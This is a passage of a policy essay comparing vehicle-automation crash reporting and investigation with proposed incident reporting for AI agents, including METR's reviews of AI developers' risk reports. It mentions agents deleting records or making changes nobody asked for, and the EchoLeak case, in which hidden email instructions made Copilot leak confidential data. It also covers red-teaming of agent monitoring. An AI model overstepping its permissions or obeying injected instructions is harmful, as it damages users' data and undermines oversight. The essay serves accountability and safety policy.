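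Vague thresholds are easy to evade. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state data-breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Under those laws, companies did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. The study also found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average, which suggests that a well-drafted mandate can change behaviour.

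Agents have no equivalent of an airbag deployment to trigger a report, but when one causes serious trouble, people usually respond in ways that software records, such as restoring a backup, disputing a card payment or revoking the agent's access. A regulator could require a company to check for a reportable incident after any of these events. Some would be false alarms, since people also restore backups after hardware faults, but a company could rule those out quickly.

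Regulators also have to decide how to count a failure that recurs. If a faulty update makes an agent delete records at 300 firms, that could count as one incident or 300. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes how the AI Incident Database treats later cases as "variants" of a known incident if they have the same causes, cause similar harms and involve the same systems. A reporting rule could similarly require one report for the fault and a running count of the firms affected.

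### Who finds out

A car maker designs the car and may receive data from it. With an agent, several parties typically hold different parts of the story:

| Party | What it can usually see | What it may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Text going into and out of the model | Whether the deleted records mattered |
| Agent builder | The agent's use of tools, and any errors | What the user meant, and losses that appear later |
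| Deploying firm | Its own losses and the permissions it granted | Whether other firms had the same failure |
| User | The request and perhaps the damage | Why the agent did it |

Anthropic and OpenAI fill the first two roles for their own programming agents. But even a company that fills both can miss harm that passes through another agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives an example in which one agent sends malicious code or instructions to another, and the first agent's operator would not see the effects.

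Automated monitoring will miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A reporting rule therefore needs to use customer complaints, which rarely go to the government. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority.

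The agent builder is usually best placed to report an incident, because it deals with the customer and can see the agent's actions. The deploying firm could pass on what it knows about the loss, and the model developer could supply records on request. California puts the duty on the model developer alone, but that company may never hear of the wholesaler.

### What shows that the agent was acting

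Agents often work through the account of the person who started them, so after the deletion, the database's log may show only that an employee's account removed 6,000 records. US crash recorders have a similar gap because they aren't required to record whether automation was on. With agents, the firm can easily fix this by giving each one its own account, so that every system it uses records its actions separately.

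Finding the cause of an incident takes more evidence. Ezell and colleagues mention a user who gave an agent remote access to a computer and walked away. The agent made changes nobody had asked for, which left the computer unusable. A record of the final command would show what broke the computer but not why the agent ran it.

They adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, which trace an accident through a chain of causes. "System factors" come from how companies trained and built the agent, including its standing instructions and the software around the model. "Contextual factors" come from the particular job, such as the wording of the task, the tools and the information available. "Cognitive errors" are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. (The term describes behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.)

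In the wholesaler's case, the surrounding software might have cut off a warning from the database before the model received it. The manager might not have explained what counted as a duplicate, or the agent might have had the right information and misread it. The builder would fix the first problem by changing its software and the second by having the agent ask for a definition. To find out which happened, investigators would need these records:

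| Evidence | Include in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant extracts with sensitive details removed | All inputs and outputs of the model and surrounding software, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation | Exact model and system version, and non-sensitive settings | Training methods, test results and a log of changes |
| Tools | Name, version, and what the agent could do with them | Each attempted action, the data returned, any errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after |

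An agent's written reasoning can also help, for example if it contains a false assumption about the records. But Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning does not always reflect how the model arrived at its action.

Logs must be kept until somebody notices the loss. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers the option of having nothing stored unless the law required it. If the wholesaler discovered the missing accounts at the end of a quarter, the best evidence might be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an agent can do more damage, such as by making purchases from a user's account.

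Outsiders rarely see this kind of evidence. In 2025, security researchers showed that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data, a flaw they called EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices described what had happened. But Ezell and colleagues could not tell from these notices whether the model had mistaken the instructions for its user's or had recognised them as suspect and followed them anyway.

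### How much to ask on the form

The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria. Sidhu and colleagues note that it covers the system's autonomy, whether several AI systems interacted, and whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. The framework also includes overreliance and human error among the possible causes, which suits agents well because many of their failures involve a person who was supposed to be checking their work.

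The European Commission's template starts with simpler questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause for a final report. That order is better because a company that had to name overreliance as a cause within days would be guessing, given that the NTSB needed 25 months to reach its conclusions about Ford's BlueCruise. The OECD's categories would be more useful in a follow-up report.

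The Commission's template asks for an incident's end date without defining it, so one company might give the day it fixed the software and another the day its customer recovered the data.

### Tasks, actions or hours

As with crashes, turning a count of reports into a rate requires a measure of use, which Mengesha and colleagues call exposure. Cars have miles, but agents have no equally obvious unit, and the choice can reverse a comparison. In this invented example, each agent causes ten wrongful deletions:

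| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Actions per task | 5 | 200 |
| Wrongful deletions per million tasks | 10 | 100 |
| Wrongful deletions per million actions | 2 | 0.5 |

Agent B looks ten times as dangerous per task but four times as safe per action. Measuring failures per hour would be worse than either, because an agent that became twice as fast without making more mistakes per task would double its hourly failure rate.

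A unit that fits the harm makes more sense. For wrongful deletions, the unit could be the number of deletions an agent makes, and for unauthorised purchases, the number of payments. Mengesha and colleagues propose a template for stating such choices: among these subjects, exposed in this way, how many suffer this harm in this period? For the wholesaler, the question might be, "Among company databases that an agent can change, how many lose live records through the agent's actions each quarter?"

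They also recommend comparing trends rather than absolute numbers, because a steady reporting bias cancels out in the comparison. Suppose a builder learns of 20% of wrongful deletions each year, and the true number rises from 100 to 150 while use grows from 1 million tasks to 3 million. Reports rise from 20 to 30, but the reported rate falls from 20 to 10 per million tasks, halving just as the true rate does.

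The method fails if the share of incidents the builder detects changes. If the builder improved its monitoring in the second year and learned of 60% of the deletions, it would file 90 reports, or 30 per million tasks. The agent would appear 50% more dangerous even though it had become twice as safe. Companies would therefore have to disclose both their incident counts and any changes in how they detect incidents.

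### Near misses

Most safety failures do no harm. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Harmless incidents can reveal a fault before it injures someone, so the aviation and nuclear power industries collect reports of them.

Aviation's main incident reporting system has received over two million reports since 1975. NASA, rather than the regulator, runs it, removes names from the reports, and shields the people who file them from most penalties. But when American railways copied the model, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim think AI may turn out more like rail, since AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. AI companies also have almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting schemes.

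Agents would generate far more near misses than aircraft do. OpenAI's automated reviewer refused seven of 10,000 actions in the company's own sample. At that rate, a service whose agents took 100 million actions a day would produce 70,000 refusals daily, many of them false alarms. A regulator could not read each one, but it could use monthly totals by type of action, with a few examples of each, to notice changes such as a tripling in attempts to delete backups.

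### What voluntary databases collect

Until official data appear, most public knowledge comes from voluntary databases:

| Database | Where its entries come from | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News reports and public submissions, selected by editors | Alleged harm and near harm |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Automated searches of news media | Harm, and hazards that could lead to it |
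| AIAAIC Repository | Public submissions | Public events that caused or could cause harm |

These databases now hold thousands of entries. According to Mengesha and colleagues, those based on news reports overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent slow or widespread harm. A chatbot linked to a death is likely to make the news, while the wholesaler's lost accounts would probably stay private. The databases also lack the logs needed to find causes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about cause, severity and extent is unavoidable.

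The number of entries can also differ greatly from the number of people affected. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 entries described individuals, while the others covered safety tests or summarised wider problems.

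The databases can show that a kind of failure exists, but not how common it is or which company's agents are safest.

### Privacy, secrecy, flooding and honest reporters

An agent's logs may contain customers' names, private emails and passwords. Ezell and colleagues would keep most of that out of the report and let investigators request the full record when a case justified it. This reduces the risk, but the company still has to store the data, and attackers can sometimes identify people in records even after their names are removed. The remaining risk is a good reason to set a fixed retention period and extend it only for suspected incidents.

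Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold information about an ordinary failure. A useful account of the wholesaler's case would state what the agent deleted, what permission it had and which version was running, without revealing how the developer trained its model. Publishing the details of a security flaw before a fix is ready, however, could help attackers.

Too many reports could also overwhelm the people who have to read them. American companies already face at least 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, spread over 22 agencies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a common framework for AI so that different bodies collect compatible information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests matching the documentation to the severity of the incident. In favour of reporting, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence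 and colleagues, argues that it spares regulators from predicting every harm, since many risks depend on context and may appear only after release.

The most difficult problem is that reporting can leave honest companies worse off. As with car makers, a company that detects more failures has more to report, and its customers' lawyers may use those reports against it. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from use in court. But full protection could leave the wholesaler unable to prove its loss. A fair compromise would bar lawyers from using the report itself as evidence of fault but keep the underlying logs available to the courts.

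Wei and Heim observe that few systems both encourage learning and hold companies accountable, because fear of punishment discourages reporting. They suggest separate systems. Reports of serious harm could be legally required and go to a regulator, while reports of near misses could go to a body with no power to issue fines.

### A minimal reporting rule

The following rule synthesizes these proposals and the record of crash reporting. No legislature has considered it in this form, and its numbers are starting points for debate.

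| Known problem in crash reporting | Provision for agents |
|---|---|
| The trigger leaves out relevant events | The builder reports any injury, any loss or disclosure of data that costs at least $10,000 or that nobody can undo, and any disputed payment of $10,000 or more |
| The company doesn't hear of the failure | Business customers must tell the builder, and the builder must check complaints, backup restorations and payment disputes |
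| Nobody can tell whether automation was on | Agents use their own accounts, and builders keep action logs for at least 90 days |
| Reports arrive late or leave out the main facts | A short report within five days and a fuller one within 30, with random audits against the logs |
| Counts do not give a rate | Builders publish quarterly totals of tasks, deletions and payments, and of incidents too small to report individually |
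| Better detection makes a company look worse | Builders publish how they find incidents, and the regulator tests this with harmless planted cases |
| Companies redact the account of what happened | The regulator publishes a plain description, and withholds only personal data and details that would help an attacker |

The duty would apply even if the user had approved the action. Otherwise, a builder could avoid reporting by showing a vague prompt before every deletion. NHTSA's order similarly requires a maker to report a qualifying crash whether or not the driver was at fault.

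Under this rule, the wholesaler would tell the builder about its lost accounts, and the builder would have five days to file a report. If four other builders using the same model filed similar reports, the regulator could ask the model's developer for its records. The unauthorised $4,000 purchase would appear in a quarterly total of smaller incidents and would not need its own report.

The rule would burden small companies. A start-up with three employees might struggle to check every complaint in time, so regulators could begin with builders whose agents carry out more than, say, a million tasks a year, and could provide free software for keeping logs. The $10,000 threshold would need review after a year, when regulators would know how many reports they were receiving each month.

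Some failures would still go unreported. A person who runs a free, open-source agent on a home computer may have no builder to report a failure to. And if nobody notices an agent's mistake, no complaint, disputed payment or restored backup will prompt a check. Only an audit of the agent's finished work could show how often mistakes go unnoticed.

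## From an investigator's finding to a fix

A finding makes a system safer only if someone changes the system and the change works. Tesla installed the remedy for its 2023 Autopilot recall on almost every affected car, but NHTSA began to question that remedy within five months. Many of NTSB's recommendations have led to no change, because nobody has to follow them. Developers of AI agents can correct their products faster than most carmakers can, but outsiders need the developers' permission to examine those products.

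### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation in August 2021 in response to eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. Tesla decided on a recall in December 2023, after seven weeks of meetings about the agency's tentative conclusions. Tesla described the defect in its recall filing (23V-838) as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". No part was broken, which may be why Tesla found only nine possibly related warranty claims.

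Tesla's remedy was a free software update, sent to the cars wirelessly. Depending on the car's hardware, it made visual alerts more prominent and simplified switching Autosteer on and off. It also added checks when drivers engaged Autosteer, used it away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to stay attentive would eventually lose access to Autosteer.

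NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows how quickly the update spread:

| End of quarter | Cars counted as remedied | Share of the 2,031,220 recalled |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% |
| December 2024 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% |
| December 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% |

The remedy came 28 months after the investigation opened. Less than four months later, nearly nine in ten cars had it installed.

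But a car counts as remedied once it has the software, whether or not its driver pays more attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24-009, to examine whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the remedy and concerns from the agency's preliminary tests of updated cars. It adds that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that a driver could easily reverse it. So a car could count as remedied with that part switched off.

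Tesla had also sent out other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall. Whether an update is part of a recall matters because a manufacturer must notify owners of a recall and report its progress, but can change or withdraw an ordinary update without doing either.

The 20 crashes do not show whether the remedy worked, because NHTSA did not present them as a complete count, many cars got the update partway through the four and a half months they cover, and some crash reports arrive late. The monthly count appears to have fallen sharply, to between four and five from about 18 in the year to August 2023, when NHTSA sorted 216 reported Autopilot crashes into the same three categories (frontal crashes, loss of grip and accidental switching off of the steering). NHTSA's *SGO Report IDs Referenced in RQ24009 Opening Resume* lists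 the report numbers, so outsiders can look up each crash, but they would also need the miles driven in updated cars to work out a rate.

Drivers may also learn to work around new alerts. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy described a 2024 study by IIHS and MIT in which drivers learned the sequence of a system's warnings and found gaps when they could do other things. A good test of the remedy would therefore follow drivers for months after the update.

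NHTSA appears not to have published a closing document for the query by early December 2026, more than 31 months after opening it. Such queries can be slow even when they don't involve driving automation. One about power brakes and steering took more than 26 months, according to the dates in NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026).

### What became of NTSB's recommendations

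NTSB grades the response to each of its recommendations. "Open" means that it still expects action, and "closed" means that it has stopped waiting, whether or not anybody acted. These were the grades in its 2026 report on the Ford crashes:

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Request | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-37, -39 and -40 | Department of Transportation and NHTSA | Recorded automation data, and reports of crashes and miles driven | Closed, unacceptable |
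| H-17-42 | Six carmakers | A better way to sense whether the driver is engaged | Open, acceptable for five and unacceptable for one |
| H-20-2 | NHTSA | An evaluation of Autopilot, and correction of any defects | Open, acceptable |
| H-20-3 and -4 | NHTSA | A driver monitoring standard, then a rule requiring it | Closed, acceptable |

The three 2017 requests for data came close to being partly met. In 2024 the Department of Transportation and NHTSA planned to consult on adding automation data to crash recorders, but NHTSA dropped the plan in 2025. NTSB then replaced the three requests with a single new recommendation on recorders, and graded the response to it unacceptable from the day it was issued. NTSB did not ask for data on miles driven in any of its six new recommendations.

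NTSB's report does not name the carmaker with the unacceptable response on driver engagement. In 2020 Robert Sumwalt, then NTSB's chairman, said that Tesla was the only one of the six carmakers that had not replied. NTSB's recommendations to the other five are also still open, nine years after it issued them.

NTSB closed the two recommendations on driver monitoring as "acceptable" because NHTSA was doing research, but there is still no US standard, so the grade does not mean that drivers are any safer. NTSB's request for an evaluation of Autopilot was followed by more concrete action. NHTSA opened an investigation the next year, which ended in the recall. NHTSA might have acted anyway, given the crashes into emergency vehicles.

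A legal deadline does not guarantee action either. In 2021 Congress gave the Department of Transportation three years to require new cars to have technology that detects impaired drivers. NHTSA missed the deadline and had given no timetable for a rule when NTSB reported on the Philadelphia crash, in which the Ford driver was drunk.

Ford's BlueCruise already had the map restriction and camera monitoring that NTSB had urged on other makers, but the two fatal crashes exposed other weaknesses, such as the glance timer. The map restriction and monitoring may have prevented other crashes, but a manufacturer that adopts every past recommendation still has to look for failures that nobody has investigated yet.

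The NTSB's new recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles. Even if Ford follows them fully, cars like the two that crashed could keep the same glance timer.

### Why the investigator is separate from the regulator

NTSB relies on publicity to get a response. In its letters about the Ford crashes, NTSB (2026) asked for replies within 90 days and told Ford that the public could read them. It would treat a reply marked confidential as no reply.

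An investigator without regulatory duties can criticise the regulator. Congress separated NTSB from the Department of Transportation in a 1974 law because an investigator may have to find fault with the department's agencies. NTSB did so in the Ford report, which blamed inconsistent crash data on inaction by the department and NHTSA. Homendy said the government left carmakers to "create and test to their own standards". If NHTSA had been the only investigator, it would have had to judge its own failure to set standards.

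The separation may also make companies more willing to cooperate, because NTSB cannot fine them or order a recall. They still have reason to be careful, since NHTSA and their customers' lawyers can read what NTSB publishes.

### Companies as parties, and Tesla's removal

The parties to an NTSB investigation, usually including the company that built the vehicle, help collect the facts. They can propose findings, but NTSB staff do the analysis and write the report.

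Ford and the local or state police were parties to the two Ford investigations. NTSB used a Ford site in Michigan, and tools that Ford does not sell, to test how Ford's software classified a driver looking at a phone. NTSB could hardly have run the test without Ford's help, but it had to trust that the equipment Ford supplied worked as it does in a customer's car. NTSB published the method and results, which reduces the risk of relying on the company under investigation but does not remove it.

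Parties must also agree not to release information from the investigation. This rule can cause conflict, as it did with Tesla in the Mountain View case in 2018. According to NTSB's letter to Elon Musk (NTSB, 2018), Tesla had already released crash data once when NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt phoned Musk on 6 April to explain the rules. Musk said Tesla wanted to remain a party, but within days the company issued another statement, which NTSB called incomplete and speculative about the cause. NTSB revoked Tesla's party status on 11 April.

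Tesla, however, said it had withdrawn from the probe, and it blamed the driver, Walter Huang (Fortune, 2018). It also argued that keeping information about Autopilot from the public was bad for safety, according to Business Insurance's *NTSB removes Tesla as a party in its probe of Autopilot crash*.

Tesla had a point, because NTSB took two years to finish its report and other drivers were using Autopilot in the meantime. But a company that publishes only the facts that suit it can settle the public's view of a crash before anyone can check them. Tesla's account was also incomplete. NTSB found that Huang had been distracted by a game on his phone, but also that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and that Tesla's monitoring of the driver was ineffective.

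Removing a company from an investigation is a mild penalty. Reuters' *Tesla, NTSB clash over Autopilot investigation* (2018) noted that Tesla might lose early access to some of the investigators' information. NTSB kept working with Tesla on two other cases because it still needed the company's engineers.

### Safety boards for AI

In 2016, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modeled on the NTSB. The United States appears not to have created one. The closest equivalent was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022 to study major computer intrusions.

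That board had no subpoena power and relied on companies to cooperate, but in 2024 it bluntly criticised Microsoft's security culture after hackers broke into government email accounts. Because an executive order, not a law, had created the board, the next administration could dismiss its members without asking Congress. It did so in January 2025, while they were still investigating the hacking of US phone companies.

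### Outside assessors inside AI companies

Without a safety board, most outside scrutiny of AI developers is voluntary. Much of it comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed whether the company's models might contribute to a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. Anthropic published the report with a review by METR, which had seen internal documents, received written answers and interviewed key employees.

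Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report and promised a further review if the revision changed METR's opinion.

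In October 2026 METR reviewed a later Anthropic report, which rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, it called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples missing from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

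Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since gone beyond reviews of finished reports. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares these arrangements with a board that had NTSB's powers:

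| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish | Redaction | Power to compel evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety board with NTSB's powers (hypothetical) | Records, systems and witnesses | Yes, by law | The board decides, within legal limits on trade secrets | Subpoena |
| METR's October 2026 review | Anthropic's report, with examples not made public | Yes | Some examples stayed out of the public version | None |
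| METR staff at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Yes, with no veto for Anthropic | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | None |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Within a scope agreed with each | Yes, but OpenAI can request delays | OpenAI can remove confidential information | None |

Redactions do less damage when the assessor can say whether they matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise. Readers still can't see the missing text, but they know that METR has seen it and whether METR considers it important.

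### Voluntary access or legal powers

The main advantages of voluntary access are speed and expertise. The NTSB's Ford report took 25 months, and in that time an AI developer might replace the model under investigation several times. Assessors inside a company can also look for faults before anyone is hurt and work with the engineers who understand the system.

Voluntary access can also lead to fixes. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported that when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models train by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

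This arrangement is weak because the developer can end it, narrow its scope or never agree to it. Anthropic compares METR's staff to examiners who work inside banks, but a bank cannot send away its examiners, who have a legal right of access. Assessors who want to be invited back may also soften their criticism. METR's reviews show little sign of this so far, but developers with the most to hide are the least likely to invite assessors.

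An investigator would most need subpoena power after serious harm, when a developer's lawyers may advise the company to say as little as possible. METR has outlined the questions that outside researchers should answer after an AI agent acts against human intent, and the access they might need. A legislature could give an investigator the right to demand that access after a death or a major loss, and leave routine assessment to voluntary agreements. The investigator would still need help from the developer's experts, so it would also need rules like the NTSB's on what parties to an investigation may publish.

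Being able to obtain evidence does not let an investigator require a fix. NTSB has had subpoena power throughout the nine years in which its requests for automation data went unmet. An AI board would have the same problem unless a regulator had to act on the board's findings or at least explain publicly why it would not.

### When the fix is a remote update

Most commercial AI agents run on models hosted on the developer's servers, so a developer can often correct a fault for all its users within a day, while a carmaker may need two years to reach the last few cars. But, as with Autopilot, distributing a correction widely would not show that it worked.

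界面新闻 (Jiemian News, 2026) reported on a Tesla fault that could cut off power steering. Tesla began sending out a software fix in October 2023 and filed a recall in February 2025. Complaints fell after the update, and NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026. Drivers notice when steering becomes heavy, so complaints are a fair measure of whether the fix worked. But few drivers complain that their car let them look away from the road, so complaints are a poor measure of remedies for inattention.

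Failures of human oversight of AI agents are more like driver inattention. Suppose a developer responds to a series of wrongful deletions by making its agent ask before it deletes anything. Every user gets the update, but those who already have a rule allowing deletions may never see the new prompt, and others may approve it without reading it. The developer could report that it had fixed 100% of its agents while wrongful deletions continued at almost the same rate. To find out whether the update worked, it would have to compare the rate of wrongful deletions before and after, or plant wrongful deletion requests and see whether users reject them.

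Remote updates can also destroy evidence. A wrecked car stays in a yard until investigators examine it, but a developer can replace a faulty model overnight, leaving nobody outside the company able to run the version that failed. Developers should therefore keep a working copy of any version involved in a serious incident, with its instructions and settings, until the investigation ends. They should also publish a dated note of each safety fix so that investigators can tell which incidents came before it.

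Developers cannot update every copy of a model. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, can keep using the faulty version indefinitely. For these users, a fix is closer to a traditional vehicle recall, in which the maker sends a notice and relies on the owner to act.
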